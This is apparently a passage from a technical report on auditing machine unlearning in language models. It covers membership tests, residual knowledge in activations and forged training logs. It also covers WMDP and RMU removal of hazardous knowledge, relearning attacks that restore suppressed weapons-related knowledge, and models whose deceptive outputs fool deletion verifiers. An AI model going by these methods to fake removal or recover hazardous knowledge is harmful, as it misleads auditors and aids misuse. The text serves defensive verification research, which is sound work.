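Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 records from ArxivMIA, a collection of scientific abstracts, and then treated 200 of them as a deletion request. They also separately fine-tuned the base model on only the other 800. They ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds.

Their membership score for a record z is its loss in the model under test divided by its loss in the base model:

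s(z) = ℓ(z; θ) / ℓ(z; θ₀)

An abstract with a loss of 3.0 in the base model and 2.4 in the tested model scores 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The audit then computes the AUC for distinguishing the 200 forget records from 300 comparison records that were never used in fine-tuning. Researchers commonly treat an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting, which is reasonable only if the comparison records have scores like those the forget records would have had if the model had never been trained on them.

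Gulati and Wunder therefore test the comparison before they test any unlearning method. They run it on the retrained models, which cannot have learned the forget records during fine-tuning, and reject it if the average AUC falls outside the range 0.45 to 0.55. They repeat this check on a second model, Qwen, and on BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts.

| Records | Retrained Llama | Retrained Qwen |
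|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, matched comparison records | not tested | 0.523 |

Reversing the score turns an AUC of 0.257 into 0.743, so the two separate the groups equally well. On BookMIA, the test would therefore have failed a supplier who had deleted the record as the patient asked.

The comparison records caused the problem. BookMIA was built to test for pretraining, so it labels some books as probably part of the base model's pretraining data and others as not. Gulati and Wunder had drawn the forget and retain sets from the first group and the comparison records from the second. When they replaced the comparison records with unused excerpts from the first group, the AUC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure and tried it on only one of the two models, but the result fits the earlier finding that a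 difference between two collections is easily mistaken for evidence of training in membership tests. A check on the base model would not have caught the problem, because the AUC before fine-tuning was 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA, both inside the accepted range.

Passing the membership test isn't enough either, because a model that has been wrecked can no longer tell any text from any other. The audit therefore also measures how far the loss moved, as a fraction of the movement that retraining causes:

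shift(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; forget set) − L(fine-tuned; forget set)]

Here P is either the forget set or the retain set, and L is the average loss on it. The shift must be at least 0.50 on the forget set and between -0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set. Suppose the loss on the forget set is 2.0 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after retraining. An unlearning method that raises it to 2.3 has a shift of 0.75. If the same method raises the loss on the retain set from 2.0 to 2.06, the shift there is 0.15, and the method passes.

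A model's loss on a record can change even when nothing has been deleted. Fine-tuning again on all 1,000 abstracts with a new random seed shifted the loss on the forget set by an average of only 0.001, so chance accounts for very little. But a routine update on 200 new records shifted it by 0.132. A supplier could therefore continue training without deleting the patient's messages and still show her that the model's loss on them had risen.

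The last requirement is that perplexity rise by no more than 10% on either the retain set or a separate set of test records, which allows the loss to rise by about 0.095 per token. A method passes only if the model it produces with each of the three seeds meets every requirement.

### No approximate method passed

Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods. One alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. Another, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget records as answers to avoid, but limits how strongly it trains against them. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the original model to match its outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. On the ArxivMIA abstracts with Llama, where the comparison was valid, none of the three methods passed at any setting, while exact retraining passed with all three seeds.

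The first method shows why auditors have to combine the requirements. Its weaker settings changed the model too little, and its stronger ones damaged it. At four of seven strengths, the average AUC was close enough to 0.5 to pass, but the perplexity on the retain set had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. An auditor who looked only at membership would have approved all four. Averages can also mislead, since at one strength they met the limits for shift and perplexity although only one of the three models met both.

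These results cover particular settings on one small model, so a larger search might find a setting that works. The thresholds are engineering choices, and a model that passes might still reproduce a deleted record word for word. Retraining took 150 steps in this experiment, and the approximate methods were allowed up to 100. A supplier of a small adapter therefore has little reason to accept this uncertainty, and can retrain the adapter and ship the result instead.

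A single patient's request is also harder to audit than a request covering 200 records. If the two groups of scores have the same distribution, the AUC for 200 forget records and 300 comparison records falls between 0.45 and 0.55 about 94% of the time. With ten forget records, it falls in that range only about 41% of the time, so the audit would usually reject a perfect deletion. Widening the range would cause the audit to accept more failed deletions.

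The developer can't run this audit, since she has neither the training set nor the supplier's training code. The patient could give her copies of the messages, and she could measure the loss on them in the old and new adapters. But without a retrained model she would not know how much the loss should have risen. The supplier, or an outside auditor with access to the supplier's data and computers, could run the whole audit. Anyone who holds both checkpoints and a list of candidate records can work out which ones the supplier deleted, so the old adapter is sensitive after a deletion request.

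### What remains in the activations

A model may stop producing a record and still represent it internally. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for such residual knowledge in models unlearned on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They trained simple linear classifiers to recognise forget-set examples from the activations of the models before and after unlearning. If Y records whether an example belongs to the forget set and B is its activation before unlearning, then

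I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

The left side is the information that B carries about Y, in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Residual knowledge is the part of this information that the activations still share after unlearning. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second column scores how closely the outputs match those of a retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match.

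| Method | Match in outputs | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raising the loss on the forget set) | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a variant of it | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU (changing the activations directly) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Exact retraining | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU score almost the same when judged by model outputs, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack. Across three model families, the amount of residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with how well brief further training restored the knowledge, which is what relearning tests measure. For a membership test, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.51.

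The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact number of bits. Every method started from the same model, so the unlearned and residual columns should add up to the same total in each row, but the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. The residual estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low value may only mean that a linear classifier could not find what was left. The measurement requires the activations of both models and examples from the forget set.

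### Whether outputs can prove deletion

The tests so far assume that the supplier is trying to comply. A dishonest supplier can alter the model's outputs to pass them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested this on image classifiers. They submitted models with deceptive outputs but unchanged internal representations to three verifiers, which used accuracy on the deleted images, a membership test, and changes in the output probabilities. The verifiers accepted 97.0% of the deceptive submissions when the request covered a whole category, such as every picture of one person, and 97.7% when it covered individual images.

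Passing a verifier that accepts 97% of fakes is almost no evidence of deletion. If the verifier also accepts every honest submission, and half of suppliers cheat, a pass lowers the chance that a supplier cheated only from 50% to 49%. Adding more output statistics would not solve this, because the supplier controls the channel they all come through.

Zhou and colleagues propose running the original and unlearned models on the same images and comparing their intermediate activations. For each image, their check measures four things:

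- whether the same units in the network are strongly active
- how far the activations as a whole have moved
- whether the image still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference images
- whether it has moved away from other images with the same label

Any update to a model changes its activations somewhat, so the check compares the deleted images with similar images that the model was supposed to keep. It then shuffles the images between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. At least two of the four measures have to show a large enough effect.

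The check accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs for whole categories and 94.9% for individual images. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of deceptive submissions, respectively. When a supplier had removed only three quarters of the requested images, the check still accepted 64.7% of requests for individual images. It also wrongly accepted about 7% of models that had received extra training on the images they were meant to forget.

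A run counts as "genuine" here if someone ran an unlearning method, whether or not the method removed everything. One of the methods, SCRUB, never passed Gulati and Wunder's audit of a language model. The check is therefore better evidence that a supplier did something to the right records than that the records' influence is gone.

The method also depends on trust in the runtime, the software that runs the two models and reports their activations. Zhou and colleagues assume these reports are accurate and leave open how to prove that the audited model is the one customers use. A hosting company could submit a retrained model for the audit and keep serving the old one. The developer is better placed because she has both adapters and can run them on her own computer. But she would need the patient's messages and comparable messages from the retained data, and nobody has yet tested the method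 on models that generate text.

### Audit evidence that the supplier builds in

A supplier might also try to create evidence of deletion on purpose. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, define an audit statistic that the supplier computes from the model before unlearning and the model after it:

G(x, y) = average over tokens t of [log p_before(yₜ) − log p_after(yₜ)]

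Here x is a question and y is its answer. A large gap means unlearning made the answer much less likely. A method is called auditable if the gap separates the forget set from the retain set, as measured by the AUC.

Some unlearning methods produce no clear gap, so the first stage of the procedure trains the unlearned model to have one. It penalises the model until the average gap on the forget set reaches 6, while holding the gap on the retain set near zero. A gap of 6 makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. Users would easily spot such a model from its odd answers, so the second stage hides it from them. The original model drafts every answer, and the system uses the unlearned model only to calculate the gap. If the gap is too large, the system discards the draft and has the original model write another without the words that caused the rejection.

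On TOFU, with a Llama model and a request to delete a tenth of the data, the average AUC across eleven unlearning methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997. The score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955, as expected, since the original model writes the answers. On a benchmark of news articles, the forget and retain sets overlap more. There the filter also blocked legitimate answers, and the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

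The high AUC shows that the supplier has a second model that recognises the deleted records. It does not show that the supplier removed them from the model that answers questions, and in this design they are still there. A patient shown the AUC would see a figure that a model was trained to produce, calculated by the supplier she wanted to check. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights of either model might use the gap to extract data that people had asked to delete. They advise against using the method on models with public weights, and the same objection would apply to an adapter that the developer downloads.

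A filter may still be what the patient needs. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that people should prefer a model that trained on their data but is guaranteed not to reveal it over one that never trained on their data but might reveal it anyway. They consider closeness to a retrained model a poor substitute for that guarantee, because tiny changes to parameters can have large effects on outputs. In the model f(x) = abx, adding 0.001 to b changes the output by 1 if a is 1,000 and x is 1. Even a retrained model can produce private or copyrighted material inferred from other sources.

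One proposal is for suppliers to state a statistical limit on how often a model reveals material from its training data. The limit is guaranteed only for inputs drawn in the same way as the ones used to set it, and someone trying to extract a patient's messages would choose prompts for that purpose. The limit also doesn't show whether the supplier still has a model trained on those messages, so it only partly answers a patient who asks whether her data was deleted.

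### Why parameters alone cannot prove a record's absence

Thudi and colleagues argued that training with a record and training without it can produce the same parameters. If so, even someone with full access to the weights could not prove by inspecting them that the record was never used.

Their argument starts from a training log, which lists the model's parameters at every step and the batch of examples used to reach the next one. A verifier checks a step by repeating it:

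‖θₜ₊₁ − g(θₜ, Bₜ)‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the training rule, Bₜ is the batch, and ε is a small tolerance for differences in how computers round numbers. A training step depends only on the batch's average gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the patient's message has a gradient of 3 while the other example in its batch has a gradient of 1, for an average of 2. Two other examples with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 also average 2, so they would produce the same step. A supplier could therefore replace the patient's batch in the log, leave the model unchanged, and claim that her message was never used, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

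They prove that such replacements exist under certain conditions. If a single example's update has total variance σ², then the average over a batch of b examples satisfies

Pr[distance from the mean ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two large batches will therefore both be close to the mean, and so close to each other. The theorem relies on generous assumptions, namely that the supplier can choose the batch size, draw unlimited new examples from the same source, and use a tolerance above zero. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires a batch of a million examples, far more than most fine-tuning sets contain.

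Forging may still work where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches of 1,000 images that contained a chosen image with batches that didn't, and the errors were about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that a supplier can only offer evidence that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and that outsiders must be able to audit the run.

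Positive evidence is still useful despite this argument. If the new adapter still recites one of the patient's messages, a forged log does not refute that evidence. It is also hard to see which other examples could have taught a model a long random canary.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first seemed. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recomputation varies. At standard precision, the largest error on the same hardware was about 10⁻⁶. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones, or 100 times larger with bfloat16, a less precise number format. A verifier who knows the honest error would catch these forgeries easily. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of unlearning verification, reports that forged logs reliably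 pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³, but that is about a thousand times the largest honest error.

A patient's request is closer to the forger's best case, because only one example in a batch may need replacing. Suliman and colleagues found that replacing one example produced errors ranging from about the size an honest supplier would produce to nearly 100,000 times larger. The errors were smallest for examples the model had already learned well, because their gradients are small. But the supplier has to forge every training step that used the patient's message. If training went through the data six times, the supplier needs six good replacements, including one from early in training, when they are hardest to find.

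Setting the tolerance is difficult too. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, argue for zero, since the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce a step exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this on identical graphics processors with the right settings, but between two different processors, errors reached 10⁻⁶ even without cheating. A verifier who based her tolerance on the 10⁻⁸ errors she saw on her own machine would have accused an honest supplier. The largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than 6 million parameters, so a verifier of a language model would have to measure these errors again.

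Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain assumptions about the model, the volume of data points that match a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 100, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁹⁸, before a constant factor. A forger would almost never find such a point by chance and would have to construct one, which might look unnatural enough for a statistical test to catch. But in a batch of 1,000, one example contributes only a thousandth of the average, so its replacement can be a thousand times less exact. Text also consists of separate tokens, and a result about volumes does not carry over to it directly.

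All these replies require a complete training log, which the supplier may never have kept, and a verifier who is allowed to see the training data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of unlearning with defences against two published forging methods.

The developer could make forging much less attractive by choosing a random seed after the patient's request and asking the supplier to retrain with it. The supplier could not then pass off the old adapter and its altered log as the result. To cheat, it would have to train a new adapter on the patient's messages and forge its log, which would take more work than leaving the messages out.

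## Checking claims that dangerous knowledge was removed

A company that says its model can no longer help someone make a biological weapon can't list everything that had to be removed, as a patient can list the messages she wants deleted. The relevant knowledge is spread over textbooks, research papers and forum posts, and a model can work some of it out from facts that are harmless individually. An auditor would have to decide which documents to leave out before training the retraining reference, and training a whole language model again would usually cost too much anyway. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) calls removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", to distinguish it from removing a concept or an ability wherever the model learned it.

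Companies usually try to remove dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning, and a later fine-tune can bring it back. This affects the developer with the medical adapter even if she isn't thinking about weapons. If the maker of her base model says it removed dangerous biology knowledge, she needs to know whether that knowledge is still gone with the adapter on.

### The WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the usual test and a widely used removal method. The test, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but safe to publish.

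The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model on two sets of text with the loss

L = E_forget Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activation at token t in a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is its value before unlearning. The vector u is random but fixed, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless vector, so later layers receive little they can use to answer. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values, and neither term requires the stored facts to be erased.

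Ataee and Triantafillou tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. RMU reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 27.4% on the biology questions and from 44.6% to 25.5% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 60.2% to 51.1%.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

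accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 43.1% therefore means that it knows about 24% of the answers, and 26.5% means about 2%. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, achieved exactly this drop on the cybersecurity questions, from 43.10% to 26.47%, without changing a single weight. General knowledge fell by less than a point. Their method works in three steps:

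1. Sort the text to be forgotten into groups by subject, and store the model's average activation for each group.
2. When a question arrives, have a small separate model compare it with the groups.
3. If it is close to one, turn the main model's activation away from the stored direction. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The third step computes

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

where v is the direction to avoid and α is now the strength of the change. If h is (3, 4) and αv is (3, 0), the result is (0, 5), which has the same length as h but nothing left along the first axis.

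Turani and colleagues say that the knowledge stays in the parameters and that anyone with the weights can recover the original model. They intend the method for companies that keep their weights private, where a customer can't switch it off. Even then, any question the second step misses goes to the unmodified model. In their tests on invented authors, that step caught 86% of the questions it should have, and 74% when they wrapped the questions in text designed to get round safeguards.

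A ruined model also scores about 25%. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it got 314 of the 1,273 biology questions right. A model trained with a second method also got exactly 314, which suggests that both models were choosing the same letter every time. Their general knowledge scores had also fallen to about the level of guessing.

Sometimes the knowledge returns when the user continues the conversation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) used negative preference optimisation to reduce a Llama model's accuracy on the biology questions from 66.9% to 24.9%. When they asked the model to reconsider its answers, without saying whether they were right, accuracy rose to 47.8%. They also told it which answers were wrong and made it choose from the three remaining options.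 It chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The RMU model held up much better in the same tests. Its accuracy stayed at 26.8% after it was asked to reconsider, and it chose correctly from the three remaining options only 37% of the time. But when told that an answer was wrong and allowed to choose freely, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, whereas the other model nearly always did. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU made the model rigid on the subject without erasing what it knew. Conversation alone can't show whether they are right, because a model that has lost the knowledge behaves the same way as one that can't express it.

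In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal. Suppression stops the model from giving the answers, attenuation weakens its internal representations of the knowledge, and true forgetting makes it match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They found no method that achieves true forgetting and concluded that benchmarks such as WMDP mostly measure suppression.

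### Relearning tests

A relearning test involves training the model a little further and asking it the questions again. If the new training text does not contain the answers, a large rise in accuracy must come from knowledge that was still in the model.

Two experiments from 2024 challenged the claim that early unlearning methods remove knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues restored most of the abilities that the RMU method had suppressed. They did this by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the subject. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger split a set of facts into two groups that reveal little about each other. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. This recovered at least 88% of the lost knowledge, according to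 *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on a much wider range of methods, using 50 documents from the forget set. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 0.281, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and relearning raised it by 0.278. The table gives their results for the Llama model on the biology questions.

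| Method | TRIAGE class | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.8% | | 65.7% |
| ATU | No-op | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | Collateral dominant | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
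| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

The ATU row is good evidence that the 50 documents did not teach the model the answers. ATU had left the model almost unchanged, and the same extra training raised its score by less than a point. So the documents contained little that the original model did not know, and the 36-point rise for RMU came almost entirely from knowledge that RMU had left in the model.

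The classes in the second column describe where unlearning changed the model. For each parameter θᵢ, Ataee and Triantafillou compute the average squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts C:

Fᵢ(C) = average over x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

This measures how much the model's predictions on those texts depend on that parameter. They then calculate how far the whole list of values moved during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this for hazardous text, for neighbouring text that the model should still handle (such as ordinary biology), and for general text from Wikipedia. The rules apply in this order:

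- No-op: all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- Globally destructive: the shift on general text is over 1%, and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two.
- Partially localised: the shift on hazardous text is larger than on neighbouring text.
- Collateral dominant: the shift on neighbouring text is at least as large as on hazardous text.

On this Llama model, RMU was the only one of the twelve methods tested that changed hazardous text more than neighbouring text, and the difference (7.05% against 6.04%) is within the margin of error. A method's class also depends on the model. With the same settings, RMU was collateral dominant on Zephyr and did nothing on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.5% on the biology questions before and 83.0% afterwards. A claim to have applied RMU is therefore no evidence of removal without test results for that model.

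Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with a larger shift on hazardous text regained more accuracy. This is less informative than it sounds, because with all five methods that changed the Llama model without wrecking it, the model regained about 95% or more of the accuracy it had lost. The models that regained the most were therefore mainly those that had lost the most.

### Reading a relearning result

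A small recovery may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the method removed nothing, as with ATU, or that it destroyed the model, as with gradient ascent. Ataee and Triantafillou warn particularly about the last case, because a collapsed model looks very resistant if you see only the change in its WMDP score. An auditor therefore needs the scores from before unlearning and a test of general ability.

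A large recovery can be misleading too, since further training also repairs damage unrelated to the target. After Adaptive-RMU, the Llama model's accuracy on neighbouring computer-security questions was 30%, and relearning on hazardous documents raised it to 75%, its original level. Part of the rise on the dangerous questions may therefore have come from the model regaining a general ability to answer questions about computers. This matters for comparing methods, but not much for judging risk, since an attacker gets the knowledge back either way.

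Damage to related subjects would matter to the developer, because a clinic shouldn't want a model that does badly on questions about viruses. On a 166-question virology exam, the Llama model got 53% right with ATU and 49% with RMU. With Adaptive-RMU it got only 31%, which is close to guessing.

Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning by accident. Compressing a model can have the same effect, because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly and compression rounds the weights. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.5. The developer should therefore put the questions to the exact model her clinics will use, with the adapter on and after any compression.

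### Defences built to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations on hazardous text vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and further training quickly changes them back. In their simplified theory, the share of the change along direction k that T steps of relearning undo is about

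1 − exp(−aσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. If T is large enough to undo 90% of the change along one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance loses only 2.3% of its change.

They therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, a step they call minor component unlearning. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on four fifths of the material and testing on the rest. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

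| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered gradients | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| The same, with minor component unlearning | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the layers thought to store many facts. Most of the improvement comes from filtering the gradients, an earlier technique that also removes dominant directions, but from the training steps instead of the loss. The further drop from 37.2% to 31.6% is less certain, because a fifth of the cybersecurity questions is at most about 400, few enough that a gap of this size could be chance. Minor component unlearning brought a similar drop, from 50.5% to 43.3%, when added to RMU with filtered gradients, which makes chance less likely. The best combination also did little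 damage to general knowledge, which fell from 65.1% to 64.7%.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to slow relearning. Training moves a model in proportion to the gradient, so the method adds a penalty that flattens the loss on harmful text around the released weights. It also makes the curvature of the loss much greater in some directions than in others, which forces gradient descent to take small steps. After relearning on 60 examples, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26% to 63% with negative preference optimisation alone, and to 36% with the added protection.

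In a longer test in the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a protected Llama model on harmful instructions. The share of its answers that were harmful was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. When they raised the learning rate fivefold and kept to five passes, the share was 34.3%. They conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

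Resistance to further training also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. Łucki and colleagues recovered much of what RMU had suppressed by removing certain directions from the activations, without any training.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Because removal is so hard to establish, a company could instead avoid teaching the model the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered text. The filter removes documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. It first runs a check that takes little compute on every document, which limits how many need a more careful check. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

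The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. It is a far harder test than the 50 documents that undid RMU. These models come close to the retraining reference for a whole body of knowledge, though the filter determines which documents count as part of it.

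However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to read and reason about biology, which also makes the model useful. A company that connects a filtered model to the internet should therefore test the model with that connection.

Filtering may also offer less protection when the missing data are small and easy to get. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such data, and it gained some of the missing predictive ability.

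Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so the developer's supplier can't apply it to a base model that somebody else has already trained. The supplier can keep dangerous text out of the adapter's training set, but the base model may still contain dangerous knowledge.

### A claim that a verifier can test

No test can establish that a model has completely lost a body of knowledge, because someone could always train it for longer or find a new attack. A relearning test, like the audits on AuditBench, can also miss knowledge the model still has. But a company can support a narrower claim. For example, it might report that the model was trained further on up to 10 million tokens about the subject, using any of five named methods and a stated amount of computing, and that its accuracy on questions the text does not answer stayed below 30%.

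For such a claim to mean much, the company has to show that its attacks work by running them on an ordinary RMU version of the same model. If the knowledge doesn't come back there, the attacks are too weak to prove anything about the new method. The company should also report the worst result over many training settings. An evaluator who had tried only the lower learning rate would have seen Nguyen and colleagues' 1.0% and taken it for near-perfect protection.

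With a large enough budget, further training starts to teach the subject from scratch. Testers can measure this effect by giving the same training to a model that never learned the subject, such as one from *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 26% to 45%, and a comparable filtered model rises from 26% to 40%. Leftover knowledge then needs to explain only about five points of the unlearned model's rise. The company could reasonably say that removal had worked nearly as well as filtering, though the 45% would still matter to anyone worried about misuse.

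The number of questions limits how precise the claim can be. A score of 27% on 400 questions has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the true figure is below 30%. On 1,273 questions the margin is 2.4 points, which is just enough.

To run these attacks, an outside verifier needs the weights, or at least a service that lets her fine-tune the model. With only a chat window, she can test whether the knowledge is suppressed, but Turani and colleagues achieved suppression without removing anything. The budget in the claim should match what an attacker could afford. For a model with public weights, it should allow for years of cheaper computing and better methods, since downloaded copies can't be recalled.

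## Proofs recorded during training

A complete training record would settle several questions that tests on the finished model can't, such as whether the training set contained a patient's message. But a supplier could write a false record, and it can't publish the true one without exposing the patients. Several methods let the supplier keep the data private and still leave evidence that someone else can check. The supplier has to start using these methods before or during training, so they can't help with a model whose supplier kept no records.

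### Committing to the dataset

Suppose the developer's supplier has 10,000 medical conversations, one per file. Before training, the supplier puts each file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes. Changing one character of a file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The supplier then builds a hash tree by hashing the hashes in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. Sending the developer the root commits the supplier to the dataset without revealing it.

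To show later that a file was in the dataset, the supplier reveals the file and the 14 other hashes (448 bytes) needed to recompute the root. Someone could uncover a short message by guessing it, hashing the guess and comparing the hashes, so the supplier should add a secret random string to each file before hashing it.

The root fixes which files the supplier declared, but it doesn't show that the supplier trained on them, or only on them.

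### Logging the run and repeating parts of it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a training log designed to let owners prove that they trained a model rather than stole it. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the segment if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the segments with the largest weight changes, where a forger's shortcuts are most likely to show.

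The supplier has to reveal only the examples in the segments she picks. If she repeats Q segments of k steps in each of E passes through the data, and a pass has S steps, the expected share of the dataset she sees is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

With batches of eight, the supplier's 10,000 files make 1,250 steps per pass. If it trains for three passes and saves the adapter every 50 steps, the log has 75 segments. If the developer repeated two segments from each pass, she would see about 22% of the conversations. She could probably repeat all 75, since training an adapter takes little compute, but then she would read every patient's messages. For a small fine-tune, privacy limits this kind of check more than compute does, so an auditor bound to secrecy may be better placed to do it.

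The starting point also needs checking. Jia and colleagues require either random initial weights or a separate proof for the model that training started from. The developer's case is easier because she can hash the public base model herself and confirm that the adapter's matrix B started at zero.

### False records and what exposes them

Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to fake such logs. A forger can pick "random" initial weights that happen to lie near the final ones, or construct examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block both by deriving the random seed from the dataset:

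s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ joins strings, and s_rand is a random number the trainer picks. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one file changes both, so a forger can't design an example for a particular moment in training or choose the substitute batches needed to forge a deletion.

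With a fine-tune this small, a supplier might still try many values of s_rand until one suited it, so the developer should choose s_rand herself after she receives the root. This would also stop the supplier from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers used for training.

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test for invented checkpoints. They measure how well a model has memorised an example d by comparing its loss with the average loss on held-out text:

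M(d, θ) = average held-out loss − ℓ(d; θ)

On average, this peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on d, then fades. In their main experiment, on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, they could check every segment using 1% of its examples and about 1.3% of the compute that training took. The table lists four kinds of false record that they simulated, then one that they expect their checks to miss.

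| False record | What exposes it |
|---|---|
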